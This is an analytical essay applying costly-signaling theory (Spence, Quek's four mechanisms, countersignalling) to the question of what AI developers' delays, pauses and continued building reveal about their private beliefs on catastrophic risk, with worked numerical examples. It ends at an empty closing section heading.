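# Costly signals of AI developers' private beliefs about catastrophic risk

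## What outsiders cannot see, and why costly actions might show it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often discuss the risk that their technology will cause a catastrophe. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what a company's leaders believe, because leaders who think disaster likely and leaders who think it remote but find the subject useful could say the same things. Economists and political scientists have a theory for situations like this, in which one party knows something that others want to know but cannot learn reliably from its statements. The theory centers on the costly signal, an action that requires so much sacrifice that someone without the belief in question would probably not take it. For AI developers, the sacrifice could be revenue, a finished model, or control over the company's own decisions.

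Outsiders lack some of the basic facts about AI models. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but they leave much of this undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system's capabilities and computing power to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel anyone to supply those facts until it has jurisdiction. Two state laws on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to file quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use. However, the developers write these summaries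 themselves, and the summaries are confidential.

More disclosure would help only partly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four categories of information about internal models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If every developer complied in full, outsiders would know what the models can do and who oversees them, but still not how likely management thinks a catastrophe is.

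A developer's private risk belief is the probability of catastrophe that it acts on internally, as distinct from what it says. A cook may tell guests that the oysters are safe, but whether the cook feeds them to their own children shows what the cook believes. Treating a company as one mind with one probability is a simplification, because its people disagree. But the company makes single decisions about releases and budgets, and its private risk belief is the probability that fits those decisions.

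### Who wants to know

Rivals have the most immediate use for knowing what a developer privately believes about catastrophic risk. A laboratory that is thinking of holding a model back for another two months of testing would like to know whether its competitors share its fears. If they do, they may be careful too, and the laboratory would lose little ground by waiting, but it would lose more if their warnings are for show. Brundage emphasizes this problem in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, arguing that developers who cannot tell whether others are taking precautions will cut corners for fear of falling behind. Brundage wants companies to demonstrate that they pose no significant danger to third parties, which is slightly different from demonstrating a belief, since a developer that fears catastrophe can still be dangerous. A rival or government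 trying to predict how a developer will behave would want to know both what it believes and whether it is dangerous.

A company's warning gives regulators testimony from the best-placed witness only if the company believes it; otherwise, the warning is lobbying. Investors also have a stake in what companies believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public in May 2026, and anyone buying those shares should care whether management might one day switch off a profitable product.

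Recruits stake years of their lives on what a developer really believes about catastrophic risk. Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, on a team that worked on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. In May 2026, Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a research organization to a business. Safety had been a common topic at first, Campbell said, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

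### Reasons to overstate and to understate

If developers had no stake in what others thought, one could simply ask them. They have several stakes, and these pull in opposite directions.

AI developers can benefit from warning that their technology is dangerous. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings also publicize how extraordinary the technology is. When Anthropic and OpenAI raised the alarm in September 2026, AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) pointed to money and to political goals ahead of the US midterm elections as possible motives. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives that critics allege: hype, distraction from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, and (the most popular) regulatory capture, where a company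 talks up the danger so that the government will trust only a few large firms with the technology and ban everyone else. Being thought worried can also bring a developer customers, recruits, investment or political goodwill (the reputational reward).

Alexander thinks the plot stories are all false and gives two arguments. The first is that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The second is that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies. The survey shows that the fear is common in the field, so it isn't odd for a chief executive to share it, but it doesn't show what any one company acts on. The earlier warnings are better evidence of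 belief, because the leaders had no product to promote when they gave them. But someone who was sincerely afraid in 2014 may have become less afraid since, particularly with a fortune at stake.

The need to sell, by contrast, gives developers a reason to play down the risk. A hospital may choose another supplier if it hears that its current one thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility. If something went wrong, a plaintiff could also use a written estimate of that risk as evidence. A company that admits to being frightened may also be asked why it has not stopped. Brundage notes that companies worry that sharing too much could harm their business, reputation and legal position. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) observes that they all want market share, whatever their stated missions.

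A company can have incentives to exaggerate some risks and understate others at the same time. It might exaggerate the dangers of AI five years from now, which makes its research look more important, and play down those of the model it sells today. Outsiders cannot correct for this bias by discounting every warning by the same amount, because they don't know whether a given statement exaggerates the risk or understates it.

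### Types, cheap talk and costly signals

Theorists use "type" for the hidden characteristic that an observer wants to learn. For a car insurer, an applicant's type is whether they drive carefully, which the applicant knows much better than the insurer does. An AI developer's type is whether it is worried or unworried about catastrophic risk. The developer's belief is really a probability, but splitting it crudely into two types keeps the reasoning manageable.

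An applicant's statement on the form that "I am a careful driver" is cheap talk. It costs nothing to make whether or not it is true, so careless drivers write it too. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo summarizes the same reasoning for states, saying that actors with benign and malign intentions could equally take an action that costs nothing, so it gives no credible information and observers should ignore it. That is a little strong as a general rule, since people with no reason to mislead each other communicate by talking all the time. But it fits cases where the speaker gains from being believed, as AI developers do.

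Now suppose the insurer offers a cheaper policy under which the driver pays the first $2,000 of any repair. Careful drivers expect few repairs and take it. Careless drivers expect several, so they are better off with full cover. Choosing the cheaper policy is a costly signal, an observable action that requires the sender to give something up and from which others infer what the sender knows or believes. The insurer can infer that drivers who choose this policy are careful only because the expected repair bills deter careless drivers.

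People reveal their beliefs by accident as well as on purpose. A car owner might say the brakes are fine but take the bus whenever the roads are icy. The Musk trial produced accidental evidence about OpenAI, because jurors saw emails, diary entries and text messages that were never meant for a courtroom. Campbell described another example of revealing conduct, in which Microsoft deployed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think that model was a huge risk, but objected to the precedent.

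Accidental evidence is useful because nobody staged it for an audience. But it turns up by luck, often years late, and lawyers choose which pieces the public sees. Much of what came out in May 2026 concerned whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been truthful with the board, rather than the odds of catastrophe. Such evidence may also become rarer. Some of Altman's texts became material for memes and parody songs, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. Executives who saw this will presumably write future messages knowing that a jury might read them.

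### *Decoding Intentions* and its four mechanisms

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, October 2023), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The brief is written mainly for policymakers, and two of its three case studies concern governments, one on military AI and the other on the US effort to promote AI that respects democratic values. The third covers companies that release large language models. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* had already set out a signaling framework for AI firms in May 2023, warning that a signal works only if the community receiving it interprets it as intended.

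Imbrie and colleagues define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a political, reputational or monetary cost if they back down or fail to make good. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, since the sender incurs some costs regardless of what they do later, and the authors' own list of four mechanisms includes such costs. The four come from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which began with two that James Fearon had described in 1997 for states in a crisis, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek saw that these differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms, and scholars had been working with only two of them.

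| | Sender pays regardless of later conduct | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid when signaling** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid afterwards** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

Tying hands means making a promise that will be costly to break later. For example, a developer might announce that it will test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. It bears a cost only if it ships an untested model and somebody notices, so the signal depends heavily on whether outsiders can detect a broken promise. That may be why the brief's example for companies is releasing key information about advanced models, including their training data and dangerous capabilities, which gives outsiders some means of checking.

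A sunk cost is one the sender pays up front and cannot recover, whatever happens later. One example, suggested in the brief, is a large investment in facilities for testing and evaluating models. The money is gone whether or not the developer is careful afterwards, so spending it does not bind the developer to be careful. The investment is informative only to the extent that an unworried developer would not have made it, and an unworried developer might well build the same facility if it also catches bugs that annoy customers.

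Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while the upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. A developer that commits to monitoring incidents with its systems in real time also takes on an installment cost, but it can stop paying. Quek points out that unless the sender has no way to avoid the future payments, an installment signal may also need to tie the sender's hands, for example through a contract or a public pledge.

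Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. The sender pays up front but can earn the money back, depending on what it does afterwards. The brief's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A developer that spends heavily on this recovers part of the money if it uses the results to check its models before release and so avoids failures. It recovers nothing if it shelves the research, so the spending makes more sense for a developer that means to be careful.

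Real actions tend to combine these types of signal. A company that opens a safety laboratory pays for the building up front (a sunk cost), pays salaries over time (an installment cost), and issues a press release that slightly ties its hands.

Fearon's states were signaling resolve, a willingness to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the same four mechanisms to countries building powerful AI, where one state tries to work out whether another would violate its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. Both analyses concern what the sender wants or will do, so they need adjusting before they can be applied to private beliefs about risk. A company might fear catastrophe and continue anyway, or hold back for reasons unrelated to fear, so an observer who reads its intention correctly can still get its belief wrong.

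### The brief and the OpenAI board

In its case study on companies, the brief compared OpenAI, which published a "system card" on risks and testing alongside GPT-4, with Anthropic, which delayed the release of its chatbot, Claude. Researchers received the card well, but the brief judged that it failed as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier and observers drew more from that launch than from the card. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview, but it set off a scramble among competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through review faster.

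Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. The brief had praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times investigation from December 2023 reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes Altman's response. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI's data collection when Altman called Toner to say that the paper could cause problems. Toner replied that it was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded Toner, and complained that they did not agree on "the damage of all this".

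The episode shows that Altman cared enough about a think tank's assessment of OpenAI's caution to fight over it. The email isn't evidence of what he believed about catastrophe, because any chief executive, worried or not, would dislike seeing one of the company's own directors publish a comparison that favored a rival.

According to people with knowledge of the conversations, Altman then told other directors that Tasha McCauley, also a board member, wanted Toner removed. McCauley called this "absolutely false"; an OpenAI spokesperson said that the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Toner later told an interviewer that Altman had lied to board members to try to push her out, as Fortune (2024) reported, and McCauley gave similar testimony at the 2026 trial. The directors voted to dismiss Altman on November 16, 2023. It is unclear how much the paper contributed to that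 decision. Toner thinks the press has overstated its importance, and the directors had other complaints about Altman's candor, some of them years old. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. By late on November 21, Altman had a deal to return as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

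## The condition under which a costly action reveals a belief

The CSET brief praised Anthropic for delaying Claude, which presumably cost the company money. But the delay would have cost just as much if Anthropic's leaders had thought catastrophe absurd, so the expense alone doesn't show what they believed. An action reveals a belief only if its net cost is lower for a developer that holds the belief than for one that doesn't. Net cost is the cost of the action minus everything the developer gains from it, including any boost to its reputation.

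### Spence's education model

The standard account of this condition is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Spence supposes that Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2. Both can buy education, which in this example doesn't make them more productive. Each unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

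Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match. A Group II worker who buys 1.5 units spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than the uneducated wage of 1. A Group I worker would spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so they buy none. The employer's belief turns out to be correct, and it persists. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. If the threshold were below 1, Group I would buy education too, and if it were above 2, nobody would.

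This is a separating outcome, in which the types act differently, so the action reveals the type. In a pooling outcome both types act alike, and the observer learns nothing from the action. Spence shows that pooling can be expensive. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the employer pays 1 to anyone with less than 0.4 units of education and 1.5 (the average worth) to everyone else. Both groups then buy 0.4 units, because going without would lose them more in wages than the education costs. An industry may be pooling in much the same way if every company publishes a safety policy because not having one would look bad.

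If education cost both groups the same, employers could not use it to tell them apart. Spence calls the difference in costs necessary but not sufficient, because the signal must also be available in suitable amounts. If workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not reliably deter Group I and three would be too expensive for Group II. A developer that can choose only between a free press statement and a ruinous pause has the same problem. Spence adds that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop being a signal. The same would happen with safety research that pays for itself in better products.

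In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct any mistaken belief about what education signals. Outsiders seldom learn what an AI developer privately believes about risk, so they could misread delays for years. But Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, while AI developers are few and make this kind of decision repeatedly. If a developer is caught faking a signal, outsiders may not believe its next one.

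### From education to delay

In Spence's model, education distinguishes the more productive workers because they find it easier to get. But two similar companies that delay releasing similar models for three months lose the same revenue, whatever their leaders believe. Those beliefs instead affect how much benefit each company expects from the delay. A developer worried about catastrophe thinks waiting will prevent a loss larger than the revenue it gives up.

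The condition needs five quantities:

- **c** is the cost of the delay.
- **p** is the developer's private risk belief, the chance of catastrophe if it does not delay.
- **r** is the fraction of that risk that the delay removes.
- **L** is the loss that the developer itself would suffer in a catastrophe.
- **R** is the reputational reward for delaying.

A developer that delays pays c. It receives R, and it also avoids an expected loss of p · r · L. It therefore delays if R + p · r · L is at least c. For the two types to separate, this must hold for the worried developer and fail for the unworried one. Rearranging the two requirements gives

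c − p(worried) · r · L ≤ R < c − p(unworried) · r · L

Suppose a delay costs $6 billion and halves the risk, and a catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion. The worried developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the unworried one at 1%. Before any reward, the delay is worth 0.20 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $10 billion to the worried developer and $0.5 billion to the unworried one. The lower bound on R is $6 billion − $10 billion = −$4 billion, and the upper bound is $6 billion − $0.5 billion = $5.5 billion.

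If the reward for delaying is $3 billion, the worried developer is $7 billion better off delaying and the unworried one would lose $2.5 billion, so only the worried developer delays. If the reward is $7 billion, the unworried developer also gains $1.5 billion by delaying, so both delay and an observer can't tell from the delay which one is worried.

The negative lower bound means that the worried developer would delay even if the delay damaged its reputation by up to $4 billion. It would also delay in secret, where the reward is zero, while the unworried developer would not. A secret delay that leaks years later can therefore be strong evidence that the developer was worried.

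Changing the cost of the delay moves both bounds by the same amount and leaves the distance between them at $9.5 billion. With everything else as before:

| Cost of the delay | Worried developer delays if R is at least | Unworried developer delays if R is at least | Who delays if R = $3bn | Who delays if R = $7bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | −$8bn | $1.5bn | Both | Both |
| $6bn | −$4bn | $5.5bn | Only the worried | Both |
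| $12bn | $2bn | $11.5bn | Only the worried | Only the worried |
| $18bn | $8bn | $17.5bn | Neither | Neither |

A more expensive delay can outweigh a larger reward, as the $12 billion row shows. But at $18 billion even the worried developer releases on time, so an on-time release does not prove that a developer is indifferent.

The calculation treats the reward as a fixed sum, but it depends on what observers conclude. Suppose observers initially think worried and unworried developers are equally common. They would give a developer $7 billion worth of goodwill if they were certain it was worried, and nothing if they were certain it was not. If every developer delayed, observers would still consider the two types equally likely and a delay would earn only $3.5 billion, so unworried developers would stop delaying. The reward would return to $7 billion once only worried developers delayed,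 and unworried ones would start again. In equilibrium, about 27% of unworried developers delay. An observed delay then has a 79% chance of coming from a worried developer and earns $5.5 billion, which leaves unworried developers indifferent between delaying and not delaying. Complete pooling at $7 billion, with every developer delaying, requires a reward that doesn't shrink as delays become common, which could happen if customers simply like the sound of caution.

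### Honest signals need not hurt

Intuitively, a sacrifice has to hurt to count as evidence. Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea in biology in 1975, called the handicap principle. On this theory, a peacock's tail reliably advertises the bird's strength because a weak bird could not bear the burden. John Maynard Smith later illustrated the idea with the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child can signal how needy it is. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* explains that completely honest communication is stable in this game only if signalling is a fairly heavy burden for the child. It also cautions that such models show that the principle is plausible in theory, not that animals follow it.

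Later work has undercut the general claim. Alan Grafen's mathematical model was supposed to have vindicated Zahavi, but Penn and Számadó object in *The Handicap Principle* that Grafen drew conclusions about a signal's total cost from equations that make predictions only about marginal cost, the cost of signaling a little more. They add that honest signals need not cost anything at equilibrium, even when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, and need not cost worse signalers more. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) argue in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* that the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest.

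The delay example has the same structure. The worried developer gives up $6 billion in revenue but expects to come out ahead even without a reward. The signal works because an unworried developer would lose $2.5 billion by copying the delay. A costly action can therefore reveal a company's worry even if the company would have taken it anyway, provided that an unworried company would not have.

In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) compare what a sender spends on signaling with what it would gain if it could prove its type for free. With a standard kind of cost function, the fraction of that gain wasted on signaling stays the same when the signal gets harder or the stakes rise. In their simplest case the fraction is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with the sender's perceived type and σ measures how quickly the cost advantage of higher types grows.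 Signaling therefore wastes half the gain when β and σ are equal, and a quarter when σ is three times β.

These fractions don't apply to delays, because Frankel and Kartik assume that every sender would choose the same action if nobody were watching, and a worried developer would delay even then. Frankel and Kartik cite earlier work by Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed that is closer to the case of developers, in which the waste can vanish when senders already prefer different actions.

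### Testing the premises

The argument depends on five assumptions, none of which holds perfectly: outsiders can observe the delay, the cost is real, the net cost depends on belief, the reward is bounded, and developers differ only in what they believe.

Delays are hard to observe because outsiders may not know that a model was ready. If a delay has only an even chance of being noticed, a reward of $7 billion is worth $3.5 billion in expectation, which is too little to persuade the unworried developer to delay. The delays that are noticed are then more informative than they would be if every delay were noticed. But observers can't conclude much from seeing no delay, since they may have missed one.

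The cost of a delay is often harder to verify than the delay itself. Suppose a company is so short of chips that it could not have served a new model to many customers anyway, and the delay really costs it $0.5 billion. The upper bound on the reward then falls to zero, and even an unworried developer may as well delay and take the credit. The chip shortage is a rival explanation, meaning a reason unrelated to fear of catastrophe that would produce the same action. A company may also describe three months of sales as lost when most of its customers waited and bought later.

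The net cost depends on belief to the extent that the two bounds differ, and that difference equals the difference in p multiplied by r and L. L covers only what the developer stands to lose, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares, however many other people a catastrophe would kill. Leaders may care about those people, or about their own lives, which would raise L. If L were $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the bounds would be $5 billion and $5.95 billion, and a reward of $3 billion would persuade neither developer to delay. Keeping L at $100 billion but cutting r to 0.05 would have the same effect. A developer might put r that low because it expects a competitor to release something equally dangerous in the meantime, so its decision also depends on beliefs about rivals that outsiders can't observe. The test works best for developers that think a catastrophe would ruin them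 and that their own delay would help prevent it.

New technology can also narrow the gap in signaling costs. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models applicants of high and low ability who can use AI to write an application letter. The AI saves effort for both, but it saves more for the weaker ones. A slightly better letter then no longer identifies a stronger applicant, who may have to write a much better one to stand out. If that takes more effort than recognition is worth, both kinds can end up submitting the same letter. Vaccari contrasts letters with harder evidence, such as a supervised work trial, where AI can't substitute for the applicant as easily. A developer's written safety documents resemble the letter, since an unworried company can now produce long, well-argued ones with little effort. Letting outsiders run their own tests is closer to the work trial.

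A bounded reward matters because a signal must cost more as the reward for sending it grows. In the example, a $3 billion reward calls for a delay costing more than $3.5 billion and at most $13 billion. If being thought worried won a company $200 billion in political favor, the delay would have to cost between $200.5 billion and $210 billion, which few companies could pay. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes an extreme version for states, in which a country that expects powerful AI to give it overwhelming dominance might pay almost any price to look peaceful and then wait until it can attack. The paper also warns that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look huge now may look trivial later. A developer that expects to dominate such an economy could consider $6 billion a small price for a delay that makes it look worried.

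*Demonstrating Restraint* also questions whether a type stays fixed, since governments change personnel and people change their minds. The same is true of companies, so a delay in 2023 is evidence of what the company's leaders believed at the time.

### Skill at gaming the signal

Besides holding different beliefs, some developers have more cash, better publicists or fewer scruples than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model senders who vary in two ways. Each has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from its behavior, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can push the action higher. Observers see only the action. As the incentive to look good grows, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

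A simple formula shows how this happens. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a follow-up by Frankel and Kartik (2019), sets the observed action equal to the natural action plus gaming ability times the strength of the incentive. For example, company A might naturally delay for six months and have a gaming ability of 1, while company B might naturally delay for two months and have a gaming ability of 5. With no incentive, outsiders see delays of six and two months and rank the companies correctly. At an incentive of 1, both delay for seven months. At an incentive of 2, company A delays for eight months and company B for twelve, so the less worried company looks more worried.

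This is a more serious problem than an excessive reward in the two-type example, because a large reward there made the types indistinguishable, while here it can reverse their order. Signaling models usually assume that a higher type always loses less by raising its action a little further. This assumption, called single crossing, fails when senders differ in both belief and gaming ability. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022) study a different failure, in which the comparison between two types reverses as the action gets larger. That could describe a worried developer that welcomes a short delay but dreads a long one, which would give the lead to a less careful developer.

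*Muddled Information* shows that when more observers can see an action, the existing observers can learn less from it, because the sender has more to gain by gaming it. A few safety researchers may learn a good deal from a delay that only they notice, but they will find the same action harder to interpret once journalists, investors and senators start giving credit for delays.

In the follow-up, Frankel and Kartik propose that the observer commit to reacting less strongly than the evidence seems to justify. In their illustration, an observer who adjusts to senders' behavior until the two are consistent ends up giving 0.7 units of credit per unit of action. Committing to 0.6 would make the observer's judgments more accurate, because senders would game less. But the action would then be more informative and justify a weight of 0.75, so the observer will be tempted to abandon the commitment.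 A regulator might be able to keep giving a fixed, modest amount of credit for delays. Investors and customers probably can't, because each decides alone and would be passing up useful information.

### When the most worried stay quiet

In the cases so far, a more worried developer has always been at least as likely to signal as a less worried one. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) show in *Too cool for school?* how this can fail through countersignalling, where senders of middling quality signal and the best ones don't.

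Their example is a job interview. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900, and the low and high types are equally common. Medium and high applicants had good grades and can mention them for free, while low applicants would have to lie and risk getting caught. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends high applicants, doesn't recommend low ones and has an even chance of recommending medium ones. Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for high or low and gets 650 on average, so medium applicants mention their grades. High applicants are sure of the recommendation, so they get 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning their grades. As long as lying costs low applicants at least 300, no applicant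 has a reason to change what they do.

The second source of information is essential, but it can be fairly noisy. The arrangement survives even if the boss is wrong about high and low applicants a quarter of the time, though high applicants then get only 712.5 by keeping quiet. Raising the cost of the signal can force high applicants to start signaling. If mentioning grades cost medium applicants more than 50, they would stop, and silence would no longer distinguish the high applicants. Feltovich and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people playing the high type learned to countersignal.

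For AI developers, a founder's writings from years before the company existed might play the role of the former boss. A developer with a long record of such writings could decline to sign an open letter on extinction risk because it feels no need to prove its concern, while a moderately worried competitor with no such record signs at once. An observer who counted signatures would then wrongly rank the competitor as the more worried of the two.

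Countersignalling is less plausible for actions that the sender believes will prevent a disaster. The worried developer in the delay example expects to gain $4 billion from delaying, before any reward. It would give that up only if the boost to its reputation from releasing on time were worth more than $4 billion. Countersignalling is therefore a better explanation for why a developer didn't sign than for why it didn't delay.

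## Why a developer that fears catastrophe may still build

All the leading AI developers keep building, and many people conclude that they can't really expect their products to wipe out humanity. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes a related moral claim in its headline. One can also accept that the developers are sincere and find that more alarming. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes someone who realizes that the builders mean what they say and wonders if they belong to a death cult.

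### From building to disbelief

Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. The developer keeps building.
2. If it thought AI might well cause a catastrophe, it would think that stopping made one less likely.
3. If it thought that stopping made a catastrophe less likely, it would stop.
4. So it does not think AI might well cause a catastrophe.

The logic is valid and the first premise is true, but the other two can both fail.

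Premise 3 leaves out the developer's other goals. A developer may want money, or may think the benefits justify a large risk, as patients do when they agree to dangerous surgery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy says that never developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be worse than a moderate risk to human existence. Someone with that view could be quite frightened and still want to build now.

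Whether a developer builds also depends on its ethics. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. A developer that accepted this rule would stop, while one with the same estimate of the risk that judged actions by their expected results might continue.

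Premise 2 would be fairly safe to assume if there were only one developer. When there are several, a company that stops may only change who builds the most powerful AI.

### When stopping alone is the better bet

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to explain why a developer that fears catastrophe may still build. If the developer thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it builds quickly, but only 60% if a rival does, then stopping alone would, by its own estimate, make a good outcome less likely. According to RogerDearnaley, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15–25%, so 80% reasonably approximates his view.

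Suppose the developer also gives 95% odds of a good outcome if everyone stops. Let q be the probability that its own stopping makes its rivals stop. If it stops alone, the odds of a good outcome are

q × 95% + (1 − q) × 60%

This is better than 80% only if q is above (80 − 60) / (95 − 60), or about 57%. A developer that put q at 30% would expect a 70.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it stopped and an 80% chance if it built. It would therefore build, even though it believed there was a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

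A q of 57% is hard to reach when there are several rivals. If each of three rivals had an independent 80% chance of following the developer in stopping, the chance that all three stopped would be only 51%.

Other estimates give very different thresholds:

| Developer's view | Good outcome if it builds | If a rival builds | If everyone stops | Stopping alone is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
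| Starting example | 80% | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| A tenth of the risk in every case | 98% | 96% | 99.5% | 57% |
| Rivals are much more reckless | 80% | 40% | 95% | 73% |
| It is barely safer than its rivals | 65% | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| A joint stop achieves little | 80% | 60% | 82% | 91% |
| Disaster is almost certain whoever builds | 5% | 4% | 95% | 1% |

The second row shows that a developer can be a tenth as worried as the one in the starting example and have the same threshold. But the more worried developer has ten times as much reason to race. When q is 30%, it expects stopping alone to raise the risk of catastrophe by 9.5 percentage points, while the less worried one expects a rise of about one point.

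Greater worry can also lead a developer to build when it would otherwise have stopped. Suppose two developers both put q at 50% and the chance of avoiding catastrophe after a joint stop at 95%. The first puts that chance at 80% if it builds and 70% if a rival builds instead. It stops, because stopping raises the chance to 82.5%. The second is more pessimistic, with estimates of 78% and 55%. It builds, because stopping would lower the chance to 75%. An observer who took building as a sign of disbelief would wrongly conclude that the second developer was less worried.

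This doesn't continue indefinitely. In the last row, the developer has almost nothing to lose by stopping, so even a tiny chance of influencing its rivals is reason enough to stop.

So far, stopping has meant stopping permanently. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to products and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and start training again if nobody follows. A company whose pause failed would lose some of its lead but would not leave the outcome to a rival. If the smaller lead reduced its odds from 80% to 78%, pausing would be worthwhile whenever q was above about 12%. A developer with q at 30% should therefore refuse to stop permanently but agree to try a pause, so a refusal to pause would reveal more about its beliefs than a refusal to stop permanently.

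### Anthropic's version of the argument

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a slowdown by one company could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Its February safety policy had already taken other developers into account by separating the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026).

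The fullest statement is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only the first reason concerns rivals. The other two would still apply if everyone else had stopped, so it isn't clear that Amodei would accept the 95% in the example.

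Amodei also says Anthropic is pursuing a "race to the top" rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a race to the top, a company shows that careful practices are possible, and competition makes others copy them. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in it. If this works, being in the race raises the 60% and also gives Anthropic a chance at the 80%.

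Amodei wants to slow down. In his September essay, he says that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. A developer could therefore have been as worried in 2023 as it is now and still have seen no point in a delay.

People outside the companies also defend this argument. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). His first choice is a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, pause together near the brink of superintelligence, and use their lead for safety research. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he compares stopping unilaterally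 to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil.

### What the critics say

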